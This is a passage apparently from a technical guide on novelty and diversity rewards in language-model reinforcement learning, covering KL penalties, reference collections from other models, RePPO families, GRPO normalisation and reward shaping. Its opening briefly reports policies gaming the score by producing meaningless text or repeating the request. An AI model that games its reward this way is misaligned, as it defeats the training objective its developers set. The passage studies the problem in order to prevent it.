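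A policy can also exploit either term of the score. Franceschelli and Musolesi saw some models produce meaningless text, which maximises originality, and others repeat the request, which makes the request easy to guess from the output. Keeping both terms and adding the KL penalty largely prevented this. The extra pass through the frozen copy lengthened training by half in their mathematics experiments.

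The time metaphor shows why the strength of the penalty matters so much here. Suppose that each answer earns only the originality term, −ln of its starting probability. The KL penalty pulls toward the same starting policy that the reward pushes away from, so the closed form reduces to

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a)^{\,1 - 1/\beta}$$

| | River | Thief | Ocean | Loom | Collision probability |
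|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| β = 2 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

At β = 1, the two effects cancel and every answer is equally likely. Below 1, the order reverses and the model's rarest answer becomes its most likely. CoVO's value term and its averaging over tokens change the exact figures. The value term is also essential, because the four answers here are all sensible metaphors, whereas an even spread over all possible texts would be almost entirely gibberish.

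A frozen copy of the model reflects only that model's typical outputs. A policy that moves away from them could still give the same answer as every other chatbot.

### A frozen collection from other developers

To discourage answers that are common elsewhere, a developer can sample other companies' models once on the training prompts and keep the results. Parikh's census shows how to score a short answer against such a collection. If the other models gave answer $a$ a total of $n_a$ times in $n$ answers, and $V$ is the number of distinct answers, the score in bits is

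$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{n + V}$$

The added 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. Suppose the other 104 models produced 832 tree names, 790 of them oak, and there are ten distinct names in all. Another oak scores 0.09 bits, and a tree that no other model named scores 9.7 bits.

Parikh uses this score to evaluate models, as *GENIE* does with its stories, but neither trains a model on the result. The closest training method is the surprise score of Ismayilzada and colleagues, but it uses another developer's model only to score human texts, not the policy's outputs. A developer who trains against a stored collection will therefore have to find the right reward strength by experiment.

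The census suggests that a policy could raise its score by making mistakes or by sampling more randomly. Phi-4 had the highest average, 5.30 bits, and 32% of its answers came from no other model. Parikh checked 22 of these by hand and found that 15 were valid. Most of the rest did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. When Parikh asked for the model's most probable answers instead of random samples, its score fell by about 2 bits.

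Sampling settings also affect the collection. For 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning, the average score was 1.54 bits with the providers' default settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning turned off. If the collection contains answers without reasoning and the policy reasons first, part of the measured difference will come from the settings. The developer should also limit how many models come from one family, because otherwise near-identical models would count as independent evidence that an answer is common.

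A stored collection also goes out of date, mainly because developers release new models. Parikh repeated the census after about three months on 41 models that were still available, and the new answers differed from the old ones hardly more than two random halves of the same data differ from each other. But new releases can behave quite differently from earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00 bits, while the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, so Sonnet's answers were on average about half as likely among the other models as Opus's were. The stored wording goes out of date too. In the open families that Qiu and colleagues tracked, the distance between different models' closing lines grew by 169% from 2024 to 2026.

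To keep the collection of other models' outputs current, a developer can date it and sample newer models for each training run. Changing the collection in the middle of a run would change the reward. Before replacing it, the developer can score the same responses against the old and new collections. If the responses' ranking barely changes, the old collection is still good enough.

### Different without being varied

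Even a perfectly current collection can push the policy toward a single answer. The other model in the time-metaphor example uses the river 80% of the time and the thief only 5%. If each answer earns −ln of its share there, the river earns 0.22, the ocean 2.30, and the thief and the loom 3.00 each. These rewards are fixed, so the closed form for a KL-penalized policy applies again, which Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, also build on. With $q(a)$ as the other model's share, it gives

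$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}{q(a)^{1/\beta}}$$

| | River | Thief | Ocean | Loom | Collision probability | Chance of matching the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| β = 1 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| β near 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

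At β = 1, the policy matches the other model much less often than before, but its own answers are only slightly more varied. At β = 0.5, it matches the other model even less but repeats itself more than it did before training, because it has replaced one overused metaphor with another. A developer who tracked only the last column would see steady improvement and miss the increased repetition.

The thief becomes the dominant answer because the policy already used it fairly often and the other model rarely does. The loom is just as rare in the other model and earns the same reward, but it starts with a tenth of the thief's probability and never catches up. The reward doesn't account for how often the policy itself uses an answer, so it doesn't prevent the thief from dominating.

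Real models already show this pattern. In Parikh's census, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times when asked for a cheese, while the other models mostly said "cheddar". Fable 5 seldom varied its answers, but its average score was 1.76 bits, against 1.19 for Claude Sonnet 5, so it is the more original of the two when measured against other models.

The second choice may not stay distinctive for long. When models in the census avoided the most common answer, they usually agreed on the next one. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments they named other than ketchup. An earlier version of the census asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, and 44% of the answers were durian. If several developers trained against the same collection, their models could all move to the same runner-up, and the collection would be out of date as soon as those models were released.

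A model can differ completely from another model and still repeat itself. Suppose one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief. Their answers never match, so each gets the highest possible score for difference from the other. But two answers from the same model always match, so each model has a collision probability of 1, the worst possible value. Comparing one model's answers with the other's cannot reveal this repetition, because it occurs within each model.

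### Models that train together

The river and thief models would be a reasonable result if users always received one answer from each. Some methods train such a family on purpose, and each member's reference set is then the current behavior of the others. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a method of this kind, called RePPO. The developer first chooses features to vary, such as how much of a solution is computer code. Each member $k$ then has a quality $f_k$ and a position $b_k$, which is the average of those features over its responses. The objective adds up the members' qualities and subtracts a charge for each pair:

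$$\sum_k f_k \;-\; \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i - b_j\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

The charge is large when two good members behave alike and fades as they move apart. The constant ℓ sets how far apart they must be. Differentiating the charge gives the direction in which member $k$ should move:

$$c_k = \sum_{i \ne k} \frac{2\sqrt{f_k f_i}}{\ell^2}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b_k - b_i\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right)(b_k - b_i)$$

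Each term pushes the member directly away from one of the others. If one member uses slightly more code than the rest, $c_k$ favors code, and training gives that member extra credit for responses that contain it. The push is zero between two identical members, because there is no direction to separate them in. It is strongest at a distance of about 0.71ℓ and then weakens, so members that are already far apart have little effect on each other. The program recalculates the directions after each round of sampling and keeps them fixed while it updates the members.

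RePPO departs from the exact derivative, which also weights each member's ordinary reward. When all members are equally good, that weight is 1 minus half the sum of the member's overlaps with the others. With five identical members, the weight is 1 − 4/2 = −1, so training would reward every member for getting worse. Hedayatian and colleagues found that such reversals made training extremely unstable, so they fix the weight at 1 and cap the size of the push.

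The method was tested on families of five language models that solved competition mathematics problems. The models in each family shared one frozen base model, and each had its own small set of trainable weights. Four features described the style of a correct solution: the share of Python code, the share of mathematical typesetting, how often the model checked its work, and the use of headings or lists. The comparison family received the same training without the push.

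| | Correct on one attempt | Vendi score | Author identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained independently | 42.3% | 1.04 | 41% |
| Qwen, RePPO | 41.3% | 1.85 | 82% |
| Granite, trained independently | 56.0% | 1.03 | 53% |
| Granite, RePPO | 55.0% | 2.57 | 81% |

The Vendi score is the effective number of different styles in the family, from 1 if all five members behave alike to 5 if they have nothing in common. The last column shows how often a classifier could tell which member had written a solution, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. RePPO made the members much easier to tell apart and lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point. Giving each copy of the untrained model a different style instruction worked far less well. The Vendi score never exceeded 1.11, and accuracy dropped below that of the plain base model.

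The new variety was mostly in how the models presented their solutions. One Qwen member added Python code, another wrote in lists, and two used plain prose. Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that the members differed little in strategy. Together, the members solved about as many problems as the independently trained family. A developer who wants a family to solve more problems would have to choose features that describe how a problem is solved.

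These results also don't show how varied each member's responses are. The Vendi score compares the members' average styles, and the push also depends on those averages. A member that always writes in lists and one that does so half the time can contribute equally to the family's diversity if the others never use lists. Each member gets credit for moving all its responses in the same direction, which if anything encourages a uniform style.

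Members of a family can also differ without being rewarded for covering different answers. In POETS, each member gives every sampled response a random weight, so it ignores about 37% of them and counts some more than once. The members disagree because they have effectively learned from different data, and Menet and colleagues use that disagreement to estimate how uncertain the rewards are. Training sixteen members that share most of their parameters added only 7.7% to the running time and 16.8% to memory.

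### When other models are the right comparison

The choice depends on whether users will draw on one model or several. Suppose that a family has $K$ members and each answer comes from one of them at random. Let $\bar{C}$ be the average collision probability within a member, and $\bar{M}$ the average chance that answers from two different members match. The chance that any two answers match is then

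$$C_{\text{family}} = \frac{1}{K}\,\bar{C} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar{M}$$

For the river and thief models, the collision probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50, slightly better than the 0.54 for two copies of the starting policy. In a family of five, matches between different members have 80% of the weight. If each of the five always gives one answer, and all five answers differ, the collision probability is 0.2.

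Measuring novelty against other models' outputs is right for a family of models that should cover more together than any one member could, such as models that search for different solutions to the same problem, or a service that shows one draft from each member. The members should train together so that each can adjust when another's outputs change. A fixed collection of outputs from other developers' models suits the narrower aim of making a product answer differently from its competitors, even if its own answers are predictable.

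This comparison is wrong for a single model that should give varied answers. With only one member, the formula reduces to $\bar{C}$, and differences from other models drop out. Such a model needs a penalty for matching its own samples. A developer who wants a model to be both distinctive and varied can combine that penalty with a reward for differing from other models. In the time-metaphor example, the penalty would grow as the model used the thief metaphor more often, while the reward for differing from other models would not limit that repetition.

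## Keeping training stable when the reward moves

How often a response's novelty score changes, and whether it settles, depends on the reference set.

| Reference set | What changes the score | Does it settle? |
|---|---|---|
| Other samples for the same prompt | Every policy update, because the policy writes the other samples | On average, once the policy stops changing. Chance differences between groups remain |
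| Archive with no size limit | Every stored sample | It slows down as count bonuses shrink toward zero |
| Archive of recent outputs | Every sample that enters or leaves | Yes, if the policy holds still long enough to refill the archive |
| Human text, reward for distance | Only a new corpus | Fixed from the start |
| Human text, penalty for overuse | Every policy update, because the model's own rates change | Yes, once those rates stop changing |
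| Other models, frozen | Only a new collection of outputs | Fixed from the start |
| Other models in training | Every update to any of the models | Not necessarily, since one model's change can set the others moving again |

A reward can change during training without causing problems. A penalty for overuse, for example, has to weaken as the overuse falls. A changing reward causes problems when another part of the training program treats it as fixed.

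### Estimates and stored scores that fall behind

The second network in Proximal Policy Optimization learns to predict rewards from past ones, so it lags behind a falling bonus. Suppose its estimate moves a tenth of the way toward each new reward, and the policy keeps giving one answer that earns the count bonus $1/\sqrt{N}$ on its $N$th appearance. On the tenth appearance, the bonus is 0.32, but the estimate is still 0.64. The lag is worst early on, while the bonus is falling quickly. By the hundredth appearance, the estimate is only about 5% too high.

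*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) describes how an old novelty bonus persists in the value estimates an agent uses to choose actions. The agent then explores too much and can get stuck moving back and forth between neighboring states. A language model could have a similar problem with the openings of its responses, because the second network also predicts the value of unfinished text. If the program uses those predictions to score earlier words, the opening "Time is a loom" could keep receiving credit after looms have become common. GRPO avoids this particular lag because it has no such network.

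Morere and Ramos address the moving reward by learning two estimates, one for the task and one for exploration, and choosing actions by their weighted sum. The task estimate then has a fixed target, and the weight can change at any time, even to zero, without new learning. A language model developer could copy the separate estimates but not the adjustable weight, because training builds the preference for novelty into the policy. Removing that preference would take further training on quality alone.

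Stored samples go out of date too. Suppose a program saves a response with a loom metaphor the first time one appears, along with its novelty bonus of 1. By the time the archive holds 100 loom metaphors, the correct bonus is 0.1, so training on the saved score would give the response ten times the bonus it should get. The program should store the response, its quality score and its answer class or embedding. Before each reuse, it looks up the current count, recomputes the novelty bonus, adds the quality score and then recalculates the advantages for the whole group.

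Rescoring against siblings takes more work. The old siblings came from an earlier policy, so the program has to draw fresh samples for the same prompt and compare the stored response with them. Distances from a fixed human corpus or a frozen collection stay valid, but overuse ratios do not.

Reusing a batch for a few consecutive updates is less risky. In simulations with group-based rewards, Gao and colleagues made up to eight passes over each batch. The resulting probabilities differed from the predicted ones by at most 0.074, summed over all answers. By comparison, GRPO and their corrected method ended 0.50 to 1.10 apart on the same scale.

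### A fixed weight on a fading bonus

With a fixed weight of 0.1, the count bonus adds 0.1 to the reward the first time an answer appears and 0.01 the hundredth time. The reward for correctness doesn't shrink, so the pressure toward novelty weakens relative to it. Keeping the bonus constant would require a weight that grows with $\sqrt{N}$.

Whether to compensate for the fading of a novelty bonus depends on what the bonus is for. If it is meant to help the policy find solutions to hard problems, fading is useful because the bonus interferes less once the search is over. If the finished model has to stay varied, fading is a problem because it removes the pressure against repetition while the model still tends to repeat itself.

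### How GRPO can cancel the fading

If the program adds the bonus to the reward before calculating advantages, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can completely undo the fading of the bonus. Suppose all eight solutions to a problem are correct, and seven use a common method while one uses a rarer one. The bonus depends on each method's count and has a weight of 0.1. Early in training, the count is 4 for the common method and 1 for the rarer one. Later, the counts are 400 and 100.

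| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, common method | 1.05 | 1.005 |
| Reward, rare method | 1.10 | 1.010 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0165 | 0.00165 |
| Advantage, common method | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Advantage, rare method | +2.65 | +2.65 |

The difference in reward shrinks tenfold, but so does the standard deviation. If $d$ is the difference, the rare method's advantage is

$$\frac{\tfrac{7}{8}\,d}{\tfrac{\sqrt{7}}{8}\,d} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

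Both $d$ and the weight cancel. The only correct answer in a group of eight would also receive an advantage of +2.65. The same late difference of 0.005 between two correct solutions separates their advantages by 3.02 here, about 300 times the 0.01 it would produce in a group with four correct and four wrong answers.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same effect for a bonus based on how confident the model is as it writes. They limited the bonus to 0.05 in either direction and scored answers that agreed with the majority 2 higher than answers that disagreed, so no bonus could reverse that order. But when all the answers in a group agree, the bonus's weight nearly cancels and the advantages reach full size, as they would if the bonus were replaced with random numbers.

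Correctness rewards alone cause a much milder distortion. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, the division favors nearly unanimous groups over evenly split ones. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that for rewards of 0 or 1 in groups of eight, the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. Finely graded rewards can cause far more distortion. In the same paper's experiments on training models to recommend items, an item named by one of 40 people could earn the same advantage as one named by all 40. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. This was a worst case, since another model trained normally once the researchers controlled for length.

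The distortion becomes more common as the model improves. A model that solves a problem half the time gets all eight attempts right in 0.4% of groups. This rises to 43% at 90% accuracy and 66% at 95%. Novelty therefore gains influence over training as accuracy rises, although we would expect the opposite from the count formula.

### Keeping novelty out of the normalisation

The simplest fix is to drop the division, as Li and colleagues did. In the all-correct group, the rare method's advantage would then be 0.044 early and 0.004 late, so the bonus fades as intended. They report that the division makes little difference when rewards are sparse and free of noise, so a developer with a reliable answer checker loses little by removing it. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, training with finely graded rewards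 kept improving under that rule, although scaling by group worked better for a 2-billion-parameter model.

Some programs discard unanimous groups instead. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how three methods treat the standard deviation of a group's rewards: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO drops any group in which it is zero. A novelty bonus can stop DAPO's filter from working, because eight correct answers with slightly different bonuses no longer have a standard deviation of exactly zero. The filter should therefore use correctness alone. Discarding groups also takes more computation. In the experiments for *ExTra*, DAPO had to generate about three batches for every training step.

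Adding the bonus after normalisation, as *ExTra* does, also protects ordinary correct answers in mixed groups. Suppose six of eight answers are correct, two of those six earn a full novelty bonus of 1, and the weight is 1.

| | Novel and correct | Ordinary and correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus added before normalising | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Bonus added after normalising | +1.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

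If the bonus is added first, an ordinary correct answer gets no credit. If the group had a third novel answer, the ordinary answer's advantage would be negative. The case for adding the bonus afterward rests on such algebra, because none of the ablations in *ExTra* compares the two placements.

Song and colleagues switch off their baseline-adjusted bonus in groups where every answer is correct. Otherwise, with a constant baseline of 0.5, a correct answer that had appeared 400 times would get a novelty term of 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45, and no correctness signal would offset it. Switching the term off doesn't remove any distinction between the answers, because the method counts final answers, and eight correct answers to one question all have the same count.

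Eight correct answers can use different methods, so a reward that compares whole solutions would lose useful signal if the bonus were switched off for all-correct groups. *DSDR* (2026) adds a bonus for varied correct solutions before normalising, so all-correct groups still produce a learning signal, but its size no longer reflects how different the solutions are. Adding the bonus after normalising also produces a signal and lets the developer control its size, which makes it the better choice for rewards based on methods or wording. Switching the bonus off suits rewards that count final answers. Creative writing has no all-correct groups to detect, so only adding the bonus after normalising works there.

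### Does a diversity bonus leave the best policy unchanged?

In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) use a reward that combines accuracy with a bonus for varied vocabulary, sentence patterns and other features within a single response. They describe the bonus as *reward shaping*, an extra reward meant to speed up learning, and state that it guides training without changing the optimal policy.

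Ng, Harada and Russell established in 1999 when shaping has this property. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) restates their condition. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ must have the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ, the *potential*, assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount on later rewards. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far. Take γ = 1, a potential of 0.3 for the prompt and a potential of 0 for any finished response. If one response passes through a midpoint with a potential of 0.8, its extra rewards are +0.5 and −0.8, which total −0.3. If another passes through a midpoint with a potential of 0.1, it collects −0.2 and −0.1, also −0.3. The midpoints cancel, so every response to the prompt receives the same total and their ranking by accuracy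 stays the same.

The proof by Wang and colleagues assumes that their diversity bonus has this form, and concludes that it adds the same constant to every response's reward. But GRPO subtracts whatever all responses in a group share, so such a bonus would have no effect. They then argue that the bonus helps when all responses are equally accurate, because it makes their rewards differ. These claims can't both be true when each response gets a single score. The bonus they actually compute does differ between responses, so the proof's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

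A small example shows how the best policy can change. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and diversity a weight of 0.1. A policy with 95% accuracy and a diversity score of 0.4 has a reward of 0.895. One with 92% accuracy and a diversity score of 0.9 has a reward of 0.918, so training selects for the less accurate policy.

The bonus may still be useful. Wang and colleagues compare training with and without it on six tests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama scored higher with the bonus on all six. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored higher on four, but its score dropped from 69.5% without the bonus to 66.8% with it on ethical questions, and from 69.4% to 66.9% on commonsense questions. Those drops could be chance, but if the bonus left the goal unchanged, there would be no reason to expect a trade-off.

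*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that novelty bonuses are generally not potential-based and can favor novelty over completing the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) offers ways to convert an arbitrary bonus into a form that preserves the optimal policies. This could help an agent that receives rewards throughout a long task, but it would defeat the purpose for a developer who wants the optimal policy to change so that the model writes more varied text. A developer who needs novelty only to find correct answers can lower the bonus's weight to zero before training ends.

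### Putting the counts in the prompt

Another remedy comes from research on agents that explore mazes and other simulated environments. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, note that an agent with a count bonus gets different rewards for the same move at different times, with no information to explain why. They compare this to a reward that differs between odd and even time steps, where an agent cannot choose well if it cannot tell which kind of step it is on. Their method, SOFE, gives the agent the visit counts as an extra input. The counts still change, but the reward for any combination of position and counts is now fixed.

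To check that agents used this input, the researchers gave them false counts that marked every location but one as visited, and the agents headed for the unvisited location. In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated moves, three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible score only when they received the counts. One of the three had a memory, so in principle it could have learned to track the counts without being given them.

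Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared SOFE with a method that trains separate policies for exploration and for the task. On DeepSea, a grid that is hard to explore, the results were mixed. On the largest grid, SOFE scored 0.42 to the other method's 0.10 with one learning algorithm, but 0.04 to 0.09 with another.

For a language model, the equivalent would be to put past outputs or their counts in the prompt. The time-metaphor prompt could include the line "Used so far: river 700, thief 200, ocean 80, loom 20". With that line in the prompt, a loom metaphor would earn 0.22 at any point in training. The model could learn the general skill of reading the list and choosing something rare.

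Training that skill would teach the model to write a metaphor unlike those on a list, but users normally ask only for a metaphor. Without a list, the model is in a situation it did not train for, and it may go back to rivers. An empty list doesn't solve this, because every answer then counts as equally new. The method suits a publisher that orders a thousand stories, because the publisher can supply a real list and update it after each story. The model would then rotate among the least-used answers, which makes a pure archive reward risky but would give the publisher a steady change of heroes. This rotation would not help a user who requests eight answers at once, since the model would write all eight against the same list and could make the same choice each time. The acceptance test should therefore use prompts in the form that users will send.

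The list must also contain everything the reward depends on. Counts of names or images fit easily in a prompt, but a score based on the nearest text in an archive requires the archive itself. *ExTra*'s memory of six correct solutions could add more than 24,000 tokens to the prompt, and it would reveal the answer. The method doesn't work for comparisons within a group if the siblings are generated at the same time, because none of them exists when the prompt is written.

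### Warning curves

Logging the novelty bonus separately from quality, both before and after normalisation, makes most of these problems visible. Each curve below can have more than one cause, so the middle column gives the one to check first.

| Curve | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The raw bonus falls, but the advantages it produces do not | Division by the group's standard deviation cancels the fading | Add novelty after normalising, or drop the division |
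| KL divergence from the starting model suddenly climbs | Normalisation magnifies tiny differences, or the novelty weight is too high | Inspect the all-correct groups, then lower the weight |
| The raw bonus nears zero while responses to one prompt grow more alike | A count bonus has faded under a fixed weight | Limit the archive or add a group penalty |
| Predicted reward stays above actual reward | The value network still expects old bonuses | Train separate networks for quality and novelty |
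| Saved novelty scores drift away from freshly computed ones | The program reuses outdated scores | Rescore samples before each reuse |
| Accuracy falls first on the easiest problems | The bonus discourages correct answers that have become common | Switch it off in all-correct groups |
| Average novelty rises and falls in a regular cycle | The policy is rotating through its archive, or models that train together are chasing each other | Compare several checkpoints |
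| Scores for a fixed set of old responses jump in one step | Someone replaced the corpus, the collection or the embedding model | Rescore the same responses with the old version |
| Outputs vary with a list in the prompt and repeat without one | The model relies on the list | Supply a list in use, or train partly without one |
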